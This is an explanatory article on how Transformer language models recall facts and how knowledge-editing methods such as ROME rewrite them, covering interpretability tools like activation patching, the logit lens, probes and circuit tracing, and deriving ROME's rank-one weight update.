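# Judging knowledge edits in language models whose next-token prediction is not understood

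## How does a Transformer predict the next word, and what is a knowledge edit?

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model so that it answers one factual question differently but otherwise behaves as before. Language models learn facts during training, and some are wrong from the start or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is expensive, so researchers look for smaller, more targeted changes. In *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to work from 2020 on correcting a network's mistake on one input without disturbing its answers on others.

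A language model contains no table of facts that an engineer could look up and correct. Its knowledge is in billions of numerical weights set by automatic training, and nobody can yet fully describe how those weights produce an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this the "interpretability gap", because models can do far more than anyone can explain. An editor can therefore easily check that the model gives the new answer, but it is much harder to check what the edit did to the model.

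### From a prompt to a probability

Most current language models are Transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Given the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", a model that has learned that Darrieux was a French actress continues with "French". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of test edits. The prompt here is from its first entry, with "mother tongue" changed to "mother language".

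The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Names often become several tokens. According to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for looking inside models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Other models split it differently. "Darrieux" is probably more than one token too, and several editing methods act at its last token.

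Each token then becomes a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, picture the whole computation as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Following a single column upwards gives that token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, then in the notation of Meng and colleagues

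$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors along the way.) The plus signs matter. A layer has no way to delete what earlier layers wrote, except by adding a vector that happens to cancel it. And because everything is a sum, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers, so researchers can ask how much any one component put in.

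Attention heads are the only parts that move information between tokens. For each position, a head computes weights over only that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them to the residual stream. In the example, the column for "The" has nothing before it, while the column for the final "is" can draw on the entire prompt. This is necessary because the model predicts the next word from the vector at "is" alone, and that vector began as a representation of the word "is", with no information about any actress.

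The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to the original size:

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) summarises a common interpretation of the MLP as a key-value store. In this interpretation, the first half of the MLP responds to a pattern in the incoming vector (the key), and the second half writes out what is associated with that pattern (the value). Many editing methods rely on this interpretation and treat the MLP layers as where a model stores its facts.

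After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities: if token $v$ has logit $z_v$, then

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the vocabulary held three words, and that the logits were 5 for "French", 3 for "English" and 1 for "German". The probabilities would come out at about 87%, 12% and 2%. The model's software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the whole model again for the next one.

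Because of the softmax, an edit can make "English" the most likely next word in more than one way. Raising its logit from 3 to 7 gives it a probability of 88%, with "French" second at 12%. Leaving "English" at 3 and lowering "French" from 5 to −3 also gives "English" 88%, but "German" is then second at 12% and "French" has a probability near zero. A test that measures only the probability of "English" cannot distinguish these two models. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) make the same point more generally about ordinary training on a new answer. Such training aims only to increase the answer's probability, whether by raising the answer's own logit or by lowering the others, although lowering the others can disturb alternatives that nobody intended to change.

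### From French to English

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object: (Danielle Darrieux, mother language, French). A knowledge edit is a change to the model meant to replace that fact with another that has the same subject and relation and a new object:

$$(s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*)$$

Here $o$ is the original answer, French, and $o^*$ is the new answer, English. The new fact is deliberately false. Meng and colleagues wanted statements that would not have appeared in the model's training data, so that any success must come from the edit.

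Mazzia and colleagues define an edit more generally as a pair of an input $x_e$ and a desired output $y_e$ that the model does not yet produce. The edit succeeds if the changed model gives $y_e$ for $x_e$. This condition does not refer to knowledge, but they also describe the objective as to "update the model's knowledge representation", which is a claim about the inside of the model. Researchers have used both ideas ever since, often without separating them.

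Lincroft and colleagues point out that each run of a model can draw only on its weights and the text of the prompt. An edit therefore has to alter one of these or attach something new. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new statement, often with most of the weights frozen. Learned editors, such as MEND, are second networks that predict which weight changes will install a given fact. Locate-then-edit methods pick particular layers and rewrite their MLP weights by formula. They include ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, from Meng and colleagues) and its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Other methods attach a separate store of corrections, an approach that *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) associates with updates that must continue over a model's lifetime. Finally, one can leave the model unchanged and place the fact in the prompt. An example prompt in *Persuasion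 Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) lists worked cases about other people, states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, and then asks for it. This kind of edit lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

Whatever the method, editors usually have the same three aims. The edited model should give the new answer on the edited prompt, it should give it on paraphrases of that prompt, and nothing else should change. Names for these aims vary. Mazzia and colleagues use reliability, generality and locality, and note that other papers write efficacy, paraphrase and specificity for the same things. (They add a fourth aim, low computing cost, which they say the literature tends to neglect.)

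For example, the Darrieux entry in CounterFact, which *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reprints, has two paraphrases, each with an irrelevant sentence in front. One begins with "An album was recorded for Capitol Nashville but never released", followed by the text about the language Darrieux spoke. The entry also has ten prompts about other French speakers, including Léon Blum and Montesquieu, for whom the model should still answer "French".

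Even the choice of paraphrase can introduce an assumption about what the edit means. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) lists "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" as a paraphrase, to which the edited model should answer "English". But a woman can grow up in France with English as her first language, so a model that had learned only the new fact could reasonably still answer "French".

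The word "generalization" also has more than one meaning. In the survey by Mazzia and colleagues, it covers inputs similar to the edited one. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, use a stricter sense, in which the model must carry the new fact over to complex tasks it has not seen, such as questions that take several steps of reasoning. A method that does well in the first sense can still do badly in the second.

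### Instruments for looking inside

All three aims concern what the model outputs. To find out what happens between the prompt and the output, researchers use two kinds of techniques, which Lincroft and colleagues call observational and interventional. Observational techniques read the model's internal vectors without changing them, while interventional techniques change a vector and measure how the output changes.

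Activation patching changes a model's internal vectors during a run to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two similar prompts with different answers, such as one about Darrieux and one about the English writer Douglas Adams. They run the model on the Adams prompt and save its internal vectors. Then they run it on the Darrieux prompt, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as normal. If the output moves from "French" towards "English", the replaced vector was enough to shift the answer. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the difference between the two prompts matters. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose where to edit, is a variant with only one prompt. They add random noise to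 the subject's starting vectors so that the model no longer predicts the answer, then restore one vector at a time from the run without noise and record how much of the answer's probability returns.

Patching is the strongest of the instruments here because it tests cause, but its results are narrower than they look. They hold only for the prompts compared. Restoring a clean vector in a damaged run tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, while damaging it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither implies the other. If two components can each do the job, damaging one may show little because the other takes over; they cite a case in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the loss. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on several places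 together. The noise in causal tracing is another weak point. Meng and colleagues found their results robust to different noise settings, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that with slightly less noise the model can recover the right answer on its own, which leaves nothing to restore.

The logit lens is an observational method that applies the model's final scoring matrix to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens score highest. Applying it at every layer shows how the answer develops. Benz and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL with the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, the first sign of South Africa appears at layer 39, and "South" becomes the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit to "Germany", the new answer is already on top at layer 24.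 They take this as a sign that the model does not process the edited fact as it processed the old one. However, this is a single prompt, and lens readings are only correlational. They show what someone can decode from a vector, which may differ from what later layers do with it. Middle layers may also represent information in a different format from the one the scoring matrix is suited to. The tuned lens addresses this by fitting a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens does so by using the average effect of a layer's vector on the final one.

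A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a model's internal vectors. To build a truth probe, for example, a researcher runs the model on many statements labelled true or false, saves a vector for each, and fits a linear rule that separates the two groups. The researcher can then apply the rule to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" before and after the edit. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain information correlated with the label, but not that the model uses it. The rule may also be detecting some other property that tends to accompany truth in the chosen statements. A standard safeguard is to fit a second probe to random labels and see how much better the real one does. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes another limit, which is that the researcher has to choose in advance which property to look for. For such reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic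 Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to test with interventions. One such test is to remove the probe's direction from the vector and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may still use the information, because it may also hold it elsewhere.

An experiment by Zahedi and colleagues shows that a model may not use a concept that can be read from its vectors. They gave Gemma-3-4B-it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". With the Jacobian lens they could read "Texas" in two columns of the grid, the one for "Dallas" and the one at the end of the prompt, where "Austin" then appears. When they replaced the "Texas" part of the vector at "Dallas" with "California", the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Over a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city's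 name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. At the end of the prompt, the state or country was just as readable, but the model did not use it. Likewise, "English" could be readable in an edited model without being used, or it could do everything that "French" did before the edit.

Suppose, then, that someone has made the Darrieux edit and it meets all three aims. The edited model now answers "English". What has changed?

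## What is known about how a Transformer recalls a fact, and what is not?

Anyone who has the weights from before and after the edit can list every number that changed. They can also run both models on the Darrieux prompt and record every multiplication. Researchers still call such a model opaque because nobody has a description of what it computes that is both short enough to understand and accurate enough to predict its behaviour on new prompts.

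A description of a model can easily be short or predictive without being both. The full list of weights predicts the model's behaviour perfectly, but it contains billions of numbers, and the only way to get a prediction from them is to run the model. "The model looks up Darrieux's mother tongue" is short, but nobody can use it to predict what the model will answer when asked which language Darrieux spoke with her parents, or whether changing one particular matrix would alter that answer.

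For some models, researchers have a fairly good outline of which parts matter for recalling a fact and in what order. They know much less about how the weights inside those parts turn a name into the right answer.

### MLP layers as memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical Transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the interpretation of these layers that most editing methods now rely on. They wrote the MLP formula as a sum over neurons, the individual entries of the expanded vector in the middle of the layer. Leaving out the inner bias term, this is

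$$m = \sum_i \sigma(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

where the key $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix and the value $v_i$ is the matching column of the second. If the incoming vector $h$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$, the neuron's activation is high and the layer adds a large multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream.

To find out whether the keys respond to anything recognisable, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that most activated each neuron. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

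The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the next word in the text that most activated the key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose to 3.5% in higher layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it covers only a small minority of neurons. Neurons also rarely act alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. So even on the evidence that introduced the idea, an MLP layer is not a set of separate slots that each pair a subject like "Darrieux" with an answer like "French".

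Benz and colleagues distinguish the per-neuron reading of the keys described above from a per-layer reading, which Meng and colleagues used for ROME. In the per-layer reading, the key is the whole list of neuron activations, which the second matrix maps to a value. A layer then has infinitely many possible keys instead of a few thousand. Both readings describe the same arithmetic, so the layer's output can't be used to choose between them. But they suggest different edits, because a fact might belong to a few neurons in the per-neuron reading, while in the per-layer reading it belongs to a direction across all of them.

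### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how MLP layers and attention heads work together to produce an answer. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Their account has three steps:

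1. *Subject enrichment.* At the last token of the subject, early MLP layers add a wide range of information about the subject to the residual stream, whether or not the prompt asks for it.
2. *Relation propagation.* Attention heads carry information about the relation to the final position.
3. *Attribute extraction.* In later layers, attention heads at the final position pick out the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

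If this is right, the vector at the end of "Darrieux" in the Darrieux prompt would contain information about films, France and the French language. The vector at "is" would represent a request for a language, and attention heads would then copy "French" to it from the vector at "Darrieux".

The evidence for the order of events comes from attention knockout, which sets the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity. The softmax then gives them zero weight, so no information can pass directly between the positions. The knockout was applied to several neighbouring layers at a time, since information blocked at one layer might get through at the next. Cutting the final position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.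 Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject. The same sequence appeared in prompts with a different word order, which matters for the Darrieux example because most of its relation ("The mother language of") comes before the name.

Researchers looked for subject enrichment by applying the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". To measure enrichment over many subjects, they collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each one and counted how many of the vector's top 50 tokens were among them. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, while the average of the subject's raw token vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut the share by about 88%, and doing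 the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that early MLP layers supply the information. However, the measure counts related words, and a vector can favour "Marvel" even if the model can't answer a question about who published Iron Man.

For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the top token in an attention layer's contribution to the final position was the answer the model eventually gave. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers at the same position. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads were not just passing on a word that already stood out. Extraction also depended on enrichment, because the extraction rate fell by up to half when the heads were given subject vectors from early layers.

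One of the findings is that in 30% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head were enough to map one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These models therefore store some of their information about a subject in attention heads as well as MLP layers, and most locate-then-edit methods leave attention heads unchanged.

### An answer as a sum

For nearly a third of the prompts, no single attention layer put the answer on top. One possible reason is that the answer wins only when many contributions come together, which is what Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found in Pythia-2.8B. They relied on the fact that the final vector is a sum. Apart from the normalisation step, a token's logit is a linear function of that vector, so it splits into one term for each component $c$ of the model:

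$$z_v \approx \sum_{c} u_v \cdot c$$

Here $u_v$ is the row of the final scoring matrix for token $v$, and $c$ is what each head or MLP layer added. They also split each head's term by which prompt words the head drew on.

With the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including Spain. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the final position also raise the scores of countries, without favouring the right one. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

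Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6 on its own, but the total is positive only if both add 1. The total is 0.5 for 12, so the network answers yes, and −0.5 for 8, so it answers no.

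Individual heads can be crude. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds significant support for "basketball". The relation heads mostly ignore the subject, and replacing the outputs of the top few did not reduce performance on average. These results come from a small handwritten set of prompts, and preliminary checks suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. If the account is right for the Darrieux prompt, much of the support for "French" equally supports "English", since both are languages. The difference between them comes from what the model adds because of the name. Several components contribute to that difference, and an edit might change only one of them.

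In this account, the mechanism also works in only one direction. The model gets from Darrieux to French by enriching the vector at "Darrieux", but this doesn't help it get from a description of Darrieux to her name. Chughtai and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, though they call their evidence indirect.

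### An attempt to read the lookup itself

None of this explains how the early MLP layers get from a name to information about its owner. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda tried to work that out in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They studied a very small version of the problem: how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete with a two-token name plays baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers, whose input is one vector for the first name plus one for the surname. The reduced model still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

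Adding the two names together creates a difficulty. If $f$ is any linear function of the sum, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so a linear test for basketball players that gives both of them a high score must also give a high score to at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The MLP layers must therefore use their nonlinear step to respond to the combination of first and last name.

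The simplest way to recognize Michael Jordan from his two names would be a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$, where each name counts as 1 if present and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This gives 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for anyone who shares only one of his names. The team supposed that many neurons might each do this for several athletes and output all the facts the model has stored about them. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The effects on one fact had almost no correlation with the effects on another, except for a moderate correlation between two facts that were both years. Cutting the connections between the five layers also did damage, which showed that the layers relied on each other's outputs.

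Their other idea was that the first few layers scramble each name into a vector unlike any other name's, and later layers look up the result. If so, a probe on the early layers should do no better than chance at telling which sport an athlete plays. But the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The layers did break up most of the linear structure in the names, so a looser version of the idea may be partly true, but the team found it very hard to test.

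The researchers thought they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal. This seems to me the most sobering result in the area, because the task had only three possible answers and they could inspect the relevant weights. There may also be little understandable structure to find. Nothing in the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball, so a network that has to memorise thousands of such pairs has no obvious reason to arrange them in a way that people can follow.

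The clearest finding was a single neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players than for other athletes. In random pairs of one baseball player and one other athlete, its activation was higher for the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model was using it. But on Wikipedia text the same neuron also responded to "External" in the heading "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

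### Why the parts are hard to label

A common explanation for neurons like this is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. (A feature here is any property that the model represents, such as "plays baseball".) A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three arrows set 120 degrees apart. If a model assigns a feature to each arrow and activates one at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The three features stay separate as long as they rarely occur together. If two are active at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold far more almost perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, with small amounts of interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many features, so changing its weights to edit one fact can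 disturb others.

Recalling a fact may also depend on many parts of a model that each contribute very little. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports an example in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next word. The paper uses a form of causal tracing that blanks out the subject instead of adding noise to it. Restoring any single MLP layer recovered no more than about 3% of the lost probability, but restoring the first nine layers together recovered 94%.

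When researchers remove one component of a model, other components tend to make up for it. This self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023, makes it harder still to measure what a single part contributes. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit for "French" and a later head adds 1. If removing the first head causes the later one to add 4, the logit falls only from 5 to 4, and the first head appears to contribute 1 instead of 4. The DeepMind team gave self-repair as one reason for caution about their own single-neuron results. It is also a problem for editors, because if they disable the part of a model that supplies "French", another part may supply it instead.

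### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a method that tries to get around superposition by replacing the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLP layers using a much larger number of units, of which only a few are active at a time. They call these units features, and the hope is that each one corresponds to something a person can name. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

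$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output $y^{\ell}$, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

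Replacing a model's MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". In a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but the replacement is still far from a full description of the original.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run and add an error term equal to $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer and position. These error terms guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right explanation. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is linear, so they can draw a graph of how the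 features lead from the prompt to the answer. The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They then remove the less important nodes, which typically shrinks the graph tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. They also group similar features by hand.

Their graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises sports in general, while the other starts from the name and raises basketball. When they suppressed either group of features, the answer's logit fell sharply but the other group changed comparatively little. This agrees well with the additive account, and it comes from a different method and model. The graph is less clear about how the model recognises Jordan, because one of the features they labelled with his name responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

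The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found a path through "Texas", much as Zahedi and colleagues did in Gemma. Replacing Texas with California on that path again changed the answer to "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time, so a model can reach one answer both by working it out and by something closer to memory.

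Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and even in those, they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The method sometimes fails because it copies attention weights from the original run, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because that option was marked internally as correct, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. This is a serious gap for factual recall, where attention heads do much of the selecting. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns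 as well. The method also fails when error terms make up most of the graph. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so researchers could not trace why the model refused.

It is also unclear how much the extra network adds. Ameisen and colleagues found their features substantially easier to interpret than neurons. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rates the original neurons much more favourably, comparing them with an older, related kind of learned feature. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for tracing models with public weights, so outside researchers can now investigate this question in the same models they can edit.

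### Several explanations for one behaviour

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. A network that had memorised every multiple of 6 up to 1,000 would match the additive network on every number in that range, so comparing their answers there could not distinguish them. Examining a network's internals rules out some methods, but often leaves more than one possible.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which two replacement models give different explanations of the same prompt, the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A transcoder that works one layer at a time produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement with Denmark disappeared. The shorter graph is easier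 to read, but it is wrong if the original model does go back and forth between Copenhagen and Denmark.

Interventions are the main way to choose between such explanations, but their results can be mixed. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one set of paths estimating the rough size of the answer and another computing its last digit from 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. They take the results as broad support for separate paths and warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. They also found that their graphs predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later and much worse many layers later.

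An explanation of how an edited model arrives at "English" should be tested the same way, by checking whether it predicts the results of interventions that were not used to develop the explanation.

### How far the account carries over

Most of the evidence for the three steps comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which are small and old by current standards. The general outline has held up, but the details vary by model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers play a key role in GPT-style models, but finds that models based on Alibaba's Qwen concentrate factual associations more in attention than in the MLP layers.

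The difference is larger in models that do not predict text from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* still treats the 2023 account as standard for ordinary language models. In that account, the subject's vector gathers information largely independently of the relation. But in LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's vector before the MLP layers retrieve anything. Letting the subject's tokens attend only to the relation preserved 84% of that layer's effect. The vector at "Darrieux" would then differ between a question about her "mother language" and one about her "native tongue", and an edit fitted to one wording could fail on the other.

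## How do editing methods rewrite a fact, and does it matter where?

Locate-then-edit methods all work in roughly the same way. They pick one or more MLP layers, search for a vector that would lead the model to the new answer if it appeared at the subject's name, and change the weights there to produce that vector. The arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand for a very small layer. The choice of layer is more controversial, because it was originally based on a claim about where models store facts that later experiments have cast doubt on.

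### Writing one fact with ROME

ROME changes only $W$, the second matrix of a single MLP layer. In Meng and colleagues' per-layer reading, $W$ turns a key $k$ (the layer's neuron activations) into a value $Wk$. The Darrieux edit requires a key $k_*$ that stands for her name, a value $v_*$ that leads to "English", and a new matrix $W'$ for which $W'k_* = v_*$.

To compute the key, ROME runs the model on the name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and averages the activations at the name's last token. It averages because the activations at "Darrieux" depend somewhat on the words before it.

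Many matrices satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$, and ROME chooses the one that should disturb the layer's other outputs least. Suppose the columns of $K$ are the keys the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ are the values that go with them. If $W$ is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The new matrix should minimise the same squared error, but with the extra condition that $W'k_* = v_*$. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, which here is a vector, gives

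$$W' K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

To find $\Lambda$, multiply both sides by $k_*$ and use the condition $W'k_* = v_*$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer gives now. The formula doesn't contain the old values $V$, so an editor can use it without knowing what the layer stores. The editor needs only $C$, the uncentred covariance of the keys, which records the directions in which they usually point. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The derivation assumes that training left $W$ as the best fit to some list of keys and values, but training minimises errors in predicting the next token, so this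 assumption is a convenient approximation that nobody has confirmed by observation.

The formula also gives the effect of the edit on every other key. For any key $k$,

$$W'k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

So every key receives a multiple $\alpha$ of the same change. The edited key has $\alpha = 1$, and a key is unaffected only if $\alpha$ is exactly zero.

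Take a layer with two-dimensional keys and values, and let both $W$ and $C$ be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged. Let $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 2)$. The current value is $(1, 0)$, so $\Lambda = (0,2) - (1,0) = (-1, 2)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

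The key $(1, 0)$ now gives $(0, 2)$. The key $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to the edited one and still gives $(0, 1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points partly in the same direction as the edited one, now gives $(0, 2)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The edit added 60% of the change to its output, which happens to be enough in this example to reach the new value. If $(1, 0)$ stood for Darrieux and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for another French actress, the edit would have changed both.

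The matrix $C$ is meant to reduce this kind of damage. Suppose the sample of text contained the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ once each and $(0.6, 0.8)$ nine times. With this $C$, the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives only about 9% of the change. But $(0, 1)$, which was safe before, now receives −64% of it, and its value moves from $(0, 1)$ to about $(0.64, -0.28)$. ROME protects common keys by letting rare ones change more, so a little-known subject may be at more risk than a famous one.

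### How ROME chooses the new value

Everything that makes the edit say "English" is in $v_*$, which ROME finds by gradient descent. It runs the model with a trial vector $z$ in place of the layer's output at "Darrieux" and adjusts $z$ to reduce the loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

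Here $p$ is the prompt about Darrieux's mother language, the $x_j$ are random texts placed in front of it, and $p'$ is "Danielle Darrieux is a". The first term falls as "English" becomes more likely. The second measures how far the model's predictions after $p'$ have moved from the original ones, which discourages the search from making the model treat Darrieux as some other kind of thing.

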